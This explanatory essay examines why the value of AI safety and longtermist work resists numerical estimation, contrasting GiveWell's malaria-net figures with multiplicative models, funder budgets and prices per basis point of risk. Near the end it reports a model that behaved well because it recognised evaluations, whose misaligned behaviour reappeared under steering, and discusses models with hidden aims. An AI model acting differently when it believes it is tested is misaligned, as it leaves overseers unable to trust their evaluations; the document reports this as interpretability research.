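# Why the value of AI safety research and other longtermist work is hard to estimate in numbers

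## What a cost-effectiveness estimate is, and who wants one for AI safety

A cost-effectiveness estimate is the good that someone expects an extra sum of money to do, divided by that sum. Governments use these estimates to choose between medical treatments, and donors use them to choose between charities. GiveWell, an American organisation that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, publishes them for programmes that save or improve lives in poor countries. It directed $427 million to such programmes in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026).

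Philanthropists now spend a similar sum each year on AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They have to choose between lines of research and between policies, and almost none of these options has a published cost-effectiveness ratio. The same is true of most work funded for the sake of the distant future.

### A case where the number exists

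In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant to date, $276 million for insecticide-treated mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the money will lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets and avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted, within the range of $3,000 to $8,000 that GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* gave for net campaigns as of December 2023. The $4,100 figure leaves out some costs, because other donors, chiefly the Global Fund, will pay for most of the work of distributing the nets.

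The figure of 67,000 depends on several inputs, and researchers have measured only some of them. The best evidence concerns the effect of the nets. In a randomised trial, researchers assign nets at random and compare deaths in the groups with and without them. *Bednets 4 longer malaria studies* reports one such trial, by Binka and colleagues, in which 3.92% of young children in the control group died each year, compared with 3.05% in the group with nets. The effect size is the relative fall in the death rate, here 22%. GiveWell relies mainly on Pryce and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of 23 trials. It estimates from this that each year of effective protection reduces a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the location.

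GiveWell then looked for the effect in the DRC itself, using a 2023–24 household survey to compare children born in the year after a net campaign in their province with children born just before it. *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among the children born after the campaign, close to the fall of at most 14% that GiveWell's model implies. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone cannot rule out an effect of zero.

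Surveys also show how fast nets wear out. More than 80% of infants sleep under a net just after a campaign, and around 50% do two years later. The death rate from malaria is much less certain. GiveWell uses 0.88% a year for under-fives without nets in the areas the grant covers, a figure from a mortality model based on few recorded malaria deaths. GiveWell attributes 56% of child deaths in the DRC at least partly to malaria, while a study that took tissue samples from the dead in Sierra Leone found 43%.

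Surveys cannot measure one input to the estimate, the number of nets that would not have reached anyone without GiveWell's grant. GiveWell thinks this is 46 million of the 92 million. The counterfactual value of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Estimating that difference here means guessing what the Congolese malaria programme and its other donors would have done with less money. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a review of weaknesses in its own research, GiveWell scored its progress on studying its effect on other funders at 5 out of 10.

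Guesses like this enter the calculation as probabilities. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a grant pays for a campaign that saves 1,000 lives, and there is a 40% chance that another donor would otherwise have paid for it. If that donor's money does no good elsewhere, the grant's expected counterfactual value is 0.6 × 1,000, or 600 lives.

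A donor with money left to give also needs to know the marginal value, meaning the value of the next dollar rather than the average dollar. Because GiveWell grew more confident in the Congolese death rate, it included provinces closer to its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. The last million dollars therefore probably bought less than the average million. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* puts the nets at roughly 16 times GiveWell's benchmark for comparing programmes, and notes that if the next project were at 12 times the benchmark, it would still be double the bar.

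GiveWell was still finalising its full report on the nets when it announced the grant, but it has published a complete calculation for a related programme, which gives small children monthly preventive medicine during the malaria season. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) estimates that a million dollars in Burkina Faso reaches about 176,000 children. GiveWell multiplies that number by the 0.67% who would otherwise die of malaria in a year, the 70% of those deaths that occur during the season, and the 79% effect of the medicine. This gives about 650 deaths averted, at roughly $1,500 each. GiveWell then adds other benefits and subtracts 43% for donors who might have paid anyway. The final result is 18 times the value of giving poor people cash. The table shows GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for each input, and the final result at either end of that range.

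| Input, Burkina Faso | Best guess | Range | Final result | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $5.69 | $5.30–6.50 | 16–19x | Accounts and coverage surveys |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.67% | 0.31–0.95% | 8–25x | Mortality model |
| Share of deaths in the season | 70% | 62–79% | 16–20x | Estimate |
| Fall in malaria deaths | 79% | 67–85% | 15–19x | Trials |
| Loss from displacing other donors | 43% | 23–64% | 11–24x | Judgement |

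Varying the trial result changes the estimate by about a quarter, while varying the modelled death rate changes it threefold and varying the judgement about other donors changes it twofold. The trials also have limits, since one large study of the programme in ordinary use found that malaria cases fell by 25% to 55%, compared with 75% in the trials. So even in one of the best-studied areas of philanthropy, most of the uncertainty comes from inputs that nobody has measured directly. The estimate is still usable, because the whole range in the table is above the value of cash.

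### Units for the long-term future

A longtermist intervention is work that people fund mainly for its effect on the long-term future. Much of it aims to lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Because such a catastrophe either happens or does not, deaths averted are an awkward unit, and estimators usually work with changes in probability. One unit is the basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point. A project that lowered existential risk from 5% to 4.99% would reduce it by one basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a hundred microdooms make a basis point.

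With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point would avert 800,000 expected deaths. Averting that many deaths at the price of the Congolese nets would cost about $3.3 billion. A donor who cares only about people now living could therefore pay a great deal for a one-basis-point reduction and still do better than with nets, and one who also counts future generations could pay far more. It is harder to estimate whether a particular project has reduced the risk by a basis point, a thousandth of one, or nothing, and this arithmetic doesn't help with that.

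### What the money pays for

Donors to technical research choose between research agendas, which are lines of work that each have their own problem, methods and account of how they would reduce risk. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the internal computations of a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. They hope that developers could one day use this knowledge to detect a model with hidden aims.

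Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do things that would make it a threat, such as guiding someone through producing a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several, including a SecureBio project on whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a University of Illinois project on agents' ability to mount cyberattacks.

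Theoretical alignment is the most abstract of these agendas. Researchers use mathematics and philosophy to work out what would make a very capable system pursue the goals its designers intend. One topic is corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. A small fund for corrigibility research gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of donors in the field.

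Governance work tries to change the rules and institutions around AI. Some of it involves writing standards for how developers should test, secure or document their models. Companies can adopt these standards voluntarily, and regulators can later enforce them. Other work involves drafting bills and campaigning for or against them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI regulation in the US relied on philanthropic support. Governance work can also build government capacity by giving public agencies the staff, tools and expertise to do their jobs. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, made grants for this in the first half of 2026 because it thinks regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but do not yet have the means to test for the right risks.

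### Who would use an estimate

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity whose main funder is Coefficient. Coefficient, which until recently was called Open Philanthropy, mostly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It also paid $212 million of the grant for Congolese nets (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Its staff can compare net campaigns by their cost per death averted, but they choose AI safety grants largely by judgement.

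Manifund, a platform for small public grants, gives the following budgets for the larger funders as of 1 November 2026. Many of the numbers are best guesses from public information, and the last column shows how firm each 2026 figure is.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own plan, for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Digest author's guess; the foundation has spoken of $130M or more |
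| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (guess) | $40M | Private communication |
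| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Digest author's guess |

With four smaller funds included, the 2026 column comes to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Both totals are rough, because some money is counted twice when these funders give to one another, and Coefficient's billion covers other catastrophic risks besides AI. For 2025, Coefficient reports $351 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people for the field, but its public database omits some large grants. The increase is still large enough to matter to anyone who has to allocate the money. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in their first year.

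More donors are likely to follow. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that staff of the AI company Anthropic, together with the OpenAI Foundation, could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Newly wealthy people often lack the contacts that established grantmakers rely on. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes individuals with between $100,000 and $10 million or more to give, who each have to do the same research on the field from scratch because experienced funders share their opinions privately. A public estimate would be more useful to these donors than to Coefficient, which has 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams.

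### The missing evaluator

On 5 September 2025, a donor posted a version of this request on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities, however rough. An analysis might estimate, for example, that $10 million for a given organisation would reduce the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1% (1 to 10 basis points, if the percentages refer to absolute risk). Ideally, the analyses would also compare these charities with GiveWell's best charities. The only regular review he knew of, by a writer called Larks, contained no concrete measures of impact and had ended in 2021.

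Michael Dickens replied that "there is no AI safety GiveWell". Others in Trazzi's thread pointed to partial substitutes. Nuño Sempere had built some explicit models in 2021. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year, but does not publish a ranking. An earlier attempt, *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week*, was based on about 20 hours of work and could not cover all of the 50 or more organisations in the field.

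Austin Chen of Manifund wrote in the same thread that his organisation would probably publish some rudimentary results soon. By April 2026 it had published one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and was not preparing any others. That month Brooks announced grantmaking.ai as "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety". The plan is closer to Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up companies. Every organisation and project would have a public profile, and experienced reviewers would list their top picks and explain them, but the site would not estimate how much a donation would reduce risk.

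## Multiplying out the steps from a grant to a lower risk

Most people who have tried to estimate the value of AI safety work have copied the method GiveWell uses for malaria medicine. They break the route from a grant to its result into steps, put a number on each step, and multiply. GiveWell can take some of its numbers from trials and surveys, but people estimating the value of AI safety work have to guess nearly all of theirs.

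### The standard formula

The Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, planned a detailed model of what extra money for AI safety would achieve, and expected estimating the inputs to be a major part of the work. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* introduced a simpler online calculator, which the group also hosted. The user guesses the total existential risk from highly capable AI, the number of people who will be working on safety by the time such systems exist, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling this number would avert. Its makers thought these were easier to guess than one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe, though one reader replied that he was now confused about two quantities instead of one. They expected the answer to be right to within a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

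Michael Dickens, who later answered Trazzi's question about an AI safety GiveWell, extended the calculation into a full cost-effectiveness formula:

value per dollar = a × (1/b) × c × d × e × (1/f)

The table explains each factor and gives it an invented round number to show how the formula works. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

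| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that AI causes human extinction | 10% |
| b | Number of safety researchers when AGI arrives | 1,000 |
| c | Researchers the field gains for each one a donor adds | 1 |
| d | Share of AI extinction scenarios that doubling the field would avert | 20% |
| e | Value of the future that extinction would destroy | left out |
| f | Cost of one researcher | $1 million (ten years at $100,000) |

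Factor c is below 1 if the new researcher takes a job that someone equally good would have filled, and above 1 if they draw other people into the field. Factor e converts a change in risk into lives or years of life, and depends on how long the future lasts and who counts in it. Without e, the formula gives a price for risk reduction. Here one researcher lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.2, which is 0.002 percentage points, or a fifth of a basis point. At $1 million per researcher, lowering the risk by one basis point costs $5 million.

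That is far less than the $3.3 billion it would cost to avert the same number of expected deaths with mosquito nets, but an estimator can easily get a result like this by mistake. For example, the cost has to cover the same period as the effect. If an estimator credits a researcher with ten years of influence but counts only one year's salary, the work looks ten times as cost-effective as it is.

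The formula also divides the benefit of doubling the field equally among the new people. If every doubling removed the same share of the remaining risk, the next researcher would contribute about 1.6 times as much as the formula assumes. This error is small compared with those in the other inputs.

A more serious mistake is to divide the effect of the whole field by the number of people in it. This gives the average researcher's impact, but a donor is paying for an additional researcher, so the marginal impact is the relevant one. A reader commenting on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that it made this mistake. Suppose 500 researchers would have an 8% chance of preventing a disaster and 1,000 would have a 10% chance. The average member of the larger group contributes 0.01 percentage points, but each of the last 500 adds only 0.004.

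### A worked example: the Centre for the Governance of AI

An estimator who knows what an organisation is trying to do can replace the general formula with a chain of specific events. Sempere did this in 2022 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. GovAI is a research group that began at Oxford University and had become independent by then. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had granted Oxford $429,770 in 2018 for research on the global politics of AI. Most of the post describes an experiment in which six researchers compared grants with one another, and Sempere offered the chain as an alternative.

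He first gave a single number for each step, then a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Step | Single guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1–30% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10–50% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80–100% |
| GovAI raises the chance that this goes well | from 50% to 55% | by 0.1–10 percentage points |

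The single guesses multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, a reduction in existential risk of 16.2 basis points. Sempere reported 8.1 basis points, which is correct only if the result is also multiplied by the 50% chance that things would have gone well anyway. There is no reason to do that, because the five percentage points are already the difference GovAI makes.

For the intervals, Sempere reported an average of 0.52%, or 52 basis points, but recalculating from his inputs again gives a different figure, about 0.052%, or 5.2 basis points. He remarked that the interval version came out about six times higher than the single guesses. With both figures corrected, it is about three times lower, mainly because he had become less optimistic about GovAI's effect while writing down the interval for it.

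There is roughly a four in five chance that the real effect is below even the corrected average, because a small chance of a very large effect pulls the average up. The median is only about 1.1 basis points, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.06 to 21. A funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should still use the average, but should expect most such grants to achieve less than that.

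Sempere said that the step from 50% to 55% was the key number. He based it mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become Head of Long-term Strategy and Governance at DeepMind. This is evidence that GovAI's people can reach a position of influence, but it is little help in estimating how much safer the resulting decisions would be. Sempere called the method very crude and could imagine a better estimate falling anywhere from below 0.5 to above 5 percentage points.

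The chain also covers only one route to a safer outcome. It leaves out the value of GovAI's work if an American company builds AGI, or if GovAI contributes mainly by training researchers who then work elsewhere. An estimator could add a chain for each of these other routes, but each would need its own guess about GovAI's effect.

### How uncertainty compounds

Multiplying uncertain numbers gives a product that is more uncertain than any single input. The usual way to calculate this uncertainty is to treat each factor as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a quantity that is as likely to be three times the best guess as a third of it.

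Suppose a formula has five independent factors, and each has a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), each interval has a width of 1. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and when independent bell curves are added, the squares of their widths add up:

width of the product = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

Since 10 to the power 2.24 is about 170, the top of the product's interval is roughly 170 times the bottom. An intervention that seems to cost $100 million per basis point could easily cost as little as $8 million or as much as $1.3 billion.

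This range is fairly narrow because the five guesses are treated as independent, so one that is too high tends to offset one that is too low. If a single error, such as general optimism about the field, pushed all five in the same direction, the range could be as wide as 100,000-fold.

The squared widths also show which input is worth investigating. In the GovAI chain, the interval for GovAI's effect spans a factor of 100 and accounts for about 60% of the squared width of the result. The date of AGI accounts for another third, the chance that AGI arrives in Britain for 7%, and DeepMind's share for almost nothing. If Sempere had known every input exactly except GovAI's effect, his 90% interval would still have spanned a factor of 100, compared with about 380 for the whole chain.

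Donors mostly want to compare projects, which is harder than estimating the value of one. Consider two projects whose values each depend on five independent factors, where the top of each factor's 90% interval is ten times the bottom. The ratio between the projects' values depends on all ten factors, and the top of its 90% interval is about 1,450 times the bottom. In this example, if the best estimate of one project's value is ten times the other's, that project has about an 85% chance of being more valuable.

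Projects are easier to compare when they share factors. The probability of AI extinction and the value of the future are the same for two lines of alignment research, so they cancel in the ratio of the two estimates. If three of the five factors cancel, the interval for the ratio narrows to a factor of 100, and a project that looks ten times better has a 95% chance of being better. So an estimator may be able to rank two similar projects while having very little idea how much either is worth. Fewer factors cancel when the projects address different dangers.

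### Comparing AI safety with emergency food

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people if a nuclear winter or another catastrophe cuts off sunlight, using foods such as mushrooms and bacteria grown on natural gas. Its paper *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* compares this research with AI safety work using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input many times over and records the results. The simulation includes an earlier model of AI safety, so its output is the share of draws in which food research does more good per dollar than AI safety work.

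The version that ALLFED cited in its review of 2020 gave about 95% confidence that food research was a better use of the next dollar than AI safety, and about 60% for the 100 millionth dollar. A version by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global catastrophes, gave about 100% and 80%. These are bold results, given how uncertain both estimates are. With two five-factor estimates like those above, 95% confidence that one is higher would require its best guess to be about 38 times the other's.

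In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) put his own inputs into ALLFED's model. He disagreed strongly with several of its estimates, including the probability that costs would overrun and the effect of the work if anyone had to use it. His confidence that food research was better came out at 50% for the next dollar and 15% for the 100 millionth. He did not fully trust the model even with his own inputs, because he endorsed the 50% but thought the 15% was probably too low.

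The drop from 95% to 50% made Sempere think that ALLFED's figure was badly calibrated. But he still thought that an even chance of beating AI safety, even with a sceptic's inputs, was a good result for ALLFED's field. He remained unsure whether ALLFED itself was competent. Some of his colleagues doubted it, and ALLFED had not answered his questions about its budget and staff, so he couldn't tell whether its research was good value.

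Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, took some inputs from a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk, and one version of their model still favoured food with about 86% confidence or more. A survey makes the inputs less dependent on one person's opinion, but the people surveyed had no measurements to go on either. The model also gives the probability that one option is better without showing how much better it is. A donor could reasonably prefer an option that loses in 60% of the draws if it wins by a large enough margin in the rest.

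Sempere examined ALLFED and other organisations in 2021 to see how useful numerical evaluation would be for longtermist work. For each, he listed the questions that an estimate would have to answer and tried to answer them. He did not produce figures like GiveWell's, which would have required him to put numbers on all his remaining uncertainties and then convert every organisation's results into a common unit.

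One case where Sempere got stuck was a British parliamentary group for future generations. It had spent about $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020 and recruited 75 parliamentarians, but by its own account had not yet changed any government policy. Sempere thought it promising because it was cheap and was building relationships that others could use later.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had produced far more, including testimony to Congress and a large amount of research. Sempere found the testimony thoughtful but could not tell whether it had affected policy, so he relied on Open Philanthropy's decision to give the centre $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. This is sensible for an evaluator with limited time, but it does not give donors an independent check on Open Philanthropy's judgement.

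Sempere warned readers not to use the evaluations for real decisions as they stood. He had counted two significant mistakes across 24 grants in one of his earlier reviews, and significant errors in at least three of ten cases in another.

### The value of one researcher

In April 2026, two writers applied the multiplicative method to individual careers. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low and a middle estimate of the years of human life saved per year of a researcher's work. The last column shows how much each input contributes to the gap between the two estimates.

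| Input | Low | Middle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6x |
| Expected reduction in extinction risk by the whole field | 0.01% (a 1% chance of 1%) | 2.5% (a 50% chance of 5%) | 250x |
| Researchers who share the credit | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4x |
| Years they work | 20 | 5 | 4x |
| Years of life saved per year of work | about 40 | 1 million | about 24,000x |

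On the low estimate, a researcher saves about one life a year, which a donor could match by giving roughly £2,500 a year to a good health charity. On the middle estimate, the donor would have to give £62.5 million a year. A planned high estimate, in which everyone lives until the end of the universe and the population keeps growing, was dropped because no calculator could handle the number.

Most of the gap comes from the second row, which is a pure guess about how much the field achieves. Both estimates also divide the whole field's effect by the number of researchers, so they give the average researcher's impact and probably overstate what one more researcher would add.

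*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates the effect of one additional researcher more carefully. Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know whether to work on AI safety or earn money to give away, and he tried to use only modest assumptions. He assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and that each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the risk. He also assumed that he would work for 3.6 years before AGI, which he counted as 1.7 years of full-quality research, and that there was a 30% chance nobody equally good would have filled his place. After allowing for other causes of extinction, he estimated that about 90 billion people were at stake, including future generations.

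By this estimate, he would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities to do as much good. The figure fell by half, to about $2.5 million, when the calculation used a 0.38% risk of extinction, as estimated by a group of experienced forecasters. He therefore thought the conclusion was robust, but admitted that nobody had measured the 5%.

Six weeks later, a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group Hazem had cited for the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's actual estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. Correcting this number alone would multiply his result by 33, to about $170 million a year. He left the article unchanged but added a note that he could endorse it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

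The error did not weaken Hazem's conclusion, since his figure was too low. But several readers had praised the analysis without noticing a 33-fold mistake in its most important input. If GiveWell's cost per death averted were wrong by that much, people who know the field would see at once that it was far outside the usual range. AI safety has no usual range, so $5.1 million and $170 million look equally plausible.

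Hazem's readers also objected that safety work might do harm. Dickens, who liked the analysis, thought this was its biggest omission. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of AI, replied that all of the difficulty was in making the effect positive, since even worthless work draws attention away from better work.

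A product of positive factors is never negative, however wide their intervals, so an estimator has to add the chance of harm separately. Another commenter pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By default, it assigns a small AI alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of doing good if it does have an effect. If the possible harm were as large as the possible benefit, the expected value would be 40% of what it would be without any risk of harm (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). At a 50% chance of doing good, the expected value would be zero, and below that it would be negative, so the donor would do better not to fund the project.

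*The impact you might have working on AI safety* models a career without estimating what share of the risk the field removes. It describes a race between building an AGI that would destroy humanity and solving alignment. A researcher brings the solution forward slightly, which helps only if it would otherwise have come slightly too late. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the AGI would arrive less than a year before the solution. If it is equally likely to arrive on any day of that year, someone who brings the solution forward by one day has a 4%/365 chance of preventing the catastrophe, or about one basis point (0.01%).

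This version makes the role of timing clearer, but its author described its assumptions as very strong and wrong. It assumes, for instance, that alignment is either solved or not, and that progress towards AGI does not speed up safety research. The user still has to guess how much sooner one person's work would bring the solution.

### What a basis point is worth

A funder with a reliable estimate of risk reduction still needs a threshold price, the most it should pay for a reduction of one basis point, to decide whether to make a grant. Linch Zhang asked members of the EA Forum for such prices in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), and gave his own. He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and would probably pay $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against full funding but favored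 research and seed funding. He opposed funding projects at prices far above $10 billion.

Even a rough threshold like this can rule out some projects. Zhang took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids pose a one-in-a-million existential risk this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. At Zhang's lower prices, removing all of that risk would be worth between $1 million and $10 million. If every realistic project costs much more than that, a longtermist researcher can decide against working on asteroids without estimating how effective any particular project would be.

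Zhang reached his $100 million figure by working backwards from a project he would not name, which people had recently become willing to fund. He then adjusted the figure for his own possible bias and for the money he expected donors to have. Others in the discussion used quite different methods.

| Price per basis point | Method |
|---|---|
| $34–340 million | Assume that grants from one longtermist fund are 10 to 100 times as good as global health grants |
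| $100 million–1 billion | Zhang's range |
| $3.5 billion | Value 7 billion living people at $5,000 per life saved |
| $20 billion | Ajeya Cotra's "last dollar" estimate |
| $70–333 billion | Value all future years of life, discounted at 5% or 3% a year |
| $100 trillion | The same, discounted at 0.01% a year |

The highest price in the table is about three million times the lowest, partly because people were answering different questions. The figures based on the value of lives show the most that a reduction in risk could be worth to someone with unlimited money. Zhang wanted to know what donors with a limited budget should pay, which depends on what else they could buy. If other projects reduce risk by a basis point for $300 million, paying $20 billion for the same reduction would be a mistake, even for a donor who thinks it is worth trillions. The person who produced the lowest figure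 said his method was wrong because he had simply assumed how good the grants were.

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, was estimating the value of its last dollar, the one it would spend after funding everything better. She wanted to know whether longtermist work could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money and still do a lot of good, so she looked at research to speed up the response to new diseases, which could use very large sums. Her figure of $200 trillion per world saved equals $20 billion per basis point. According to others in the discussion, she meant it as a conservative floor and thought AI safety was more cost-effective.

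If we count only people alive today, $20 billion per basis point is about $25,000 per life saved, around six times what GiveWell expects it to cost to save a life with Congolese nets. At Cotra's floor, then, the case for longtermist spending over nets depends on valuing future generations. At $1 billion per basis point, saving a life costs $1,250, so longtermist spending beats nets even without counting future generations.

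Sempere used Zhang's range to estimate the value of GovAI's work. He multiplied it by a risk reduction of 0.72%, apparently a slip for his own 0.52%, and got $7.2 billion to $72 billion. With the corrected average of 5.2 basis points (0.052%), the value is $520 million to $5.2 billion. GovAI's budget was a tiny fraction of either estimate, so he would still have called it an outstanding opportunity. At the bottom of the 90% interval, the value is only $6 million to $60 million for all of GovAI's work over the years, which makes it much less obvious that the money was well spent.

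In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his prices were off-the-cuff and not at all robust. He thought it was reasonable to use them when time was short, but worried that people would base large decisions on them and then cite one another, making a guess look like a consensus. By then he also suspected that the right price was higher. His range partly reflects how much money he thought donors would have in 2021, and funding for AI safety has since grown a great deal.

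Using such a price is somewhat circular, because Zhang derived it from a project that people had already decided to fund. A new grant that passes the test is better than that project only if the estimates for both are right. The test helps donors be consistent, but they can't use it to judge whether their existing grants are any good.

### Why anyone would want such a model

Dickens, who has built such models himself, wrote in Trazzi's thread that anyone who estimated the cost-effectiveness of an AI safety charity would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree widely about those numbers, and changing them would radically change the result. The estimates above support his point, since two sets of guesses by the same author differ by a factor of 24,000.

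He nevertheless thinks that people underrate such estimates and should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. Some critics object that a model leaves out considerations that intuition takes into account. Dickens replies that those considerations should be added to the model, which should then do better than the intuition. This is convincing for considerations that someone can state, but weaker for an experienced grantmaker's sense that a team is good, which may be accurate even if the grantmaker cannot say what it is based on.

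A model also gives other people something specific to correct, which they wouldn't have if a funder only called GovAI outstanding. Sempere preferred his GovAI chain to direct comparisons between grants for this reason, and readers can find the mistakes in his post with a calculator.

Something similar happened with one of Dickens's own models. He had compared conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, as ways to make a future superintelligent AI care about animals. When he mentioned it in Trazzi's thread, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the test had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. This made the test look about ten times more cost-effective. Kaņepājs could correct the cost because it was known, but nobody could correct the estimate of the test's effect on a superintelligent AI in the same way, because nobody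 knows the true effect.

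## What a technical research agenda changes

Every estimate of AI safety research described so far contains a guess about how much the research lowers the risk. For a particular research agenda, an estimator can break this guess down into five conditions. The research has to succeed, and it has to address the failure that would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. Developers have to adopt the result, and it has to work on later, more capable systems. The result also has to be one that nobody else would have produced in time.

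The table gives invented numbers for an interpretability programme that tries to build a detector for models with hidden aims. Each number applies only if everything above it has gone well.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% |
| Share of that risk that comes from hidden aims | 1/3 |
| Chance that the programme produces a working detector | 20% |
| Chance that developers use it | 50% |
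| Chance that it works on the systems that are dangerous | 50% |
| Chance that nobody else would have built it in time | 30% |

These multiply to 0.0005, or five basis points, which would be worth $500 million at Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point. If each of the last five numbers is twice as high as it should be, the programme is worth only $16 million.

### Interpretability, step by step

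Whether interpretability research succeeds depends on its goal. Many researchers hoped to reverse-engineer a neural network almost completely, which is an ambition of the branch called mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. According to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of this goal is probably no longer viable.

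A more modest version has worked at least once. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate rose to about 8%.

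A detector for hidden aims would not help if the catastrophe came from a terrorist using an obedient model. The chance that models develop hidden aims is also disputed. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, calls it an open empirical question whether deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but cannot justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

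Adoption is easier to observe; Anthropic, for example, used steering in its audit. Other techniques may be too expensive to adopt. Some researchers try to build models that are interpretable by design, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that this approach will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

They also report that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. Later systems will probably do more of both, so it is doubtful that the techniques will work on them. Researchers can rarely study those systems in advance, so they use models like Sonnet 4.5 as stand-ins.

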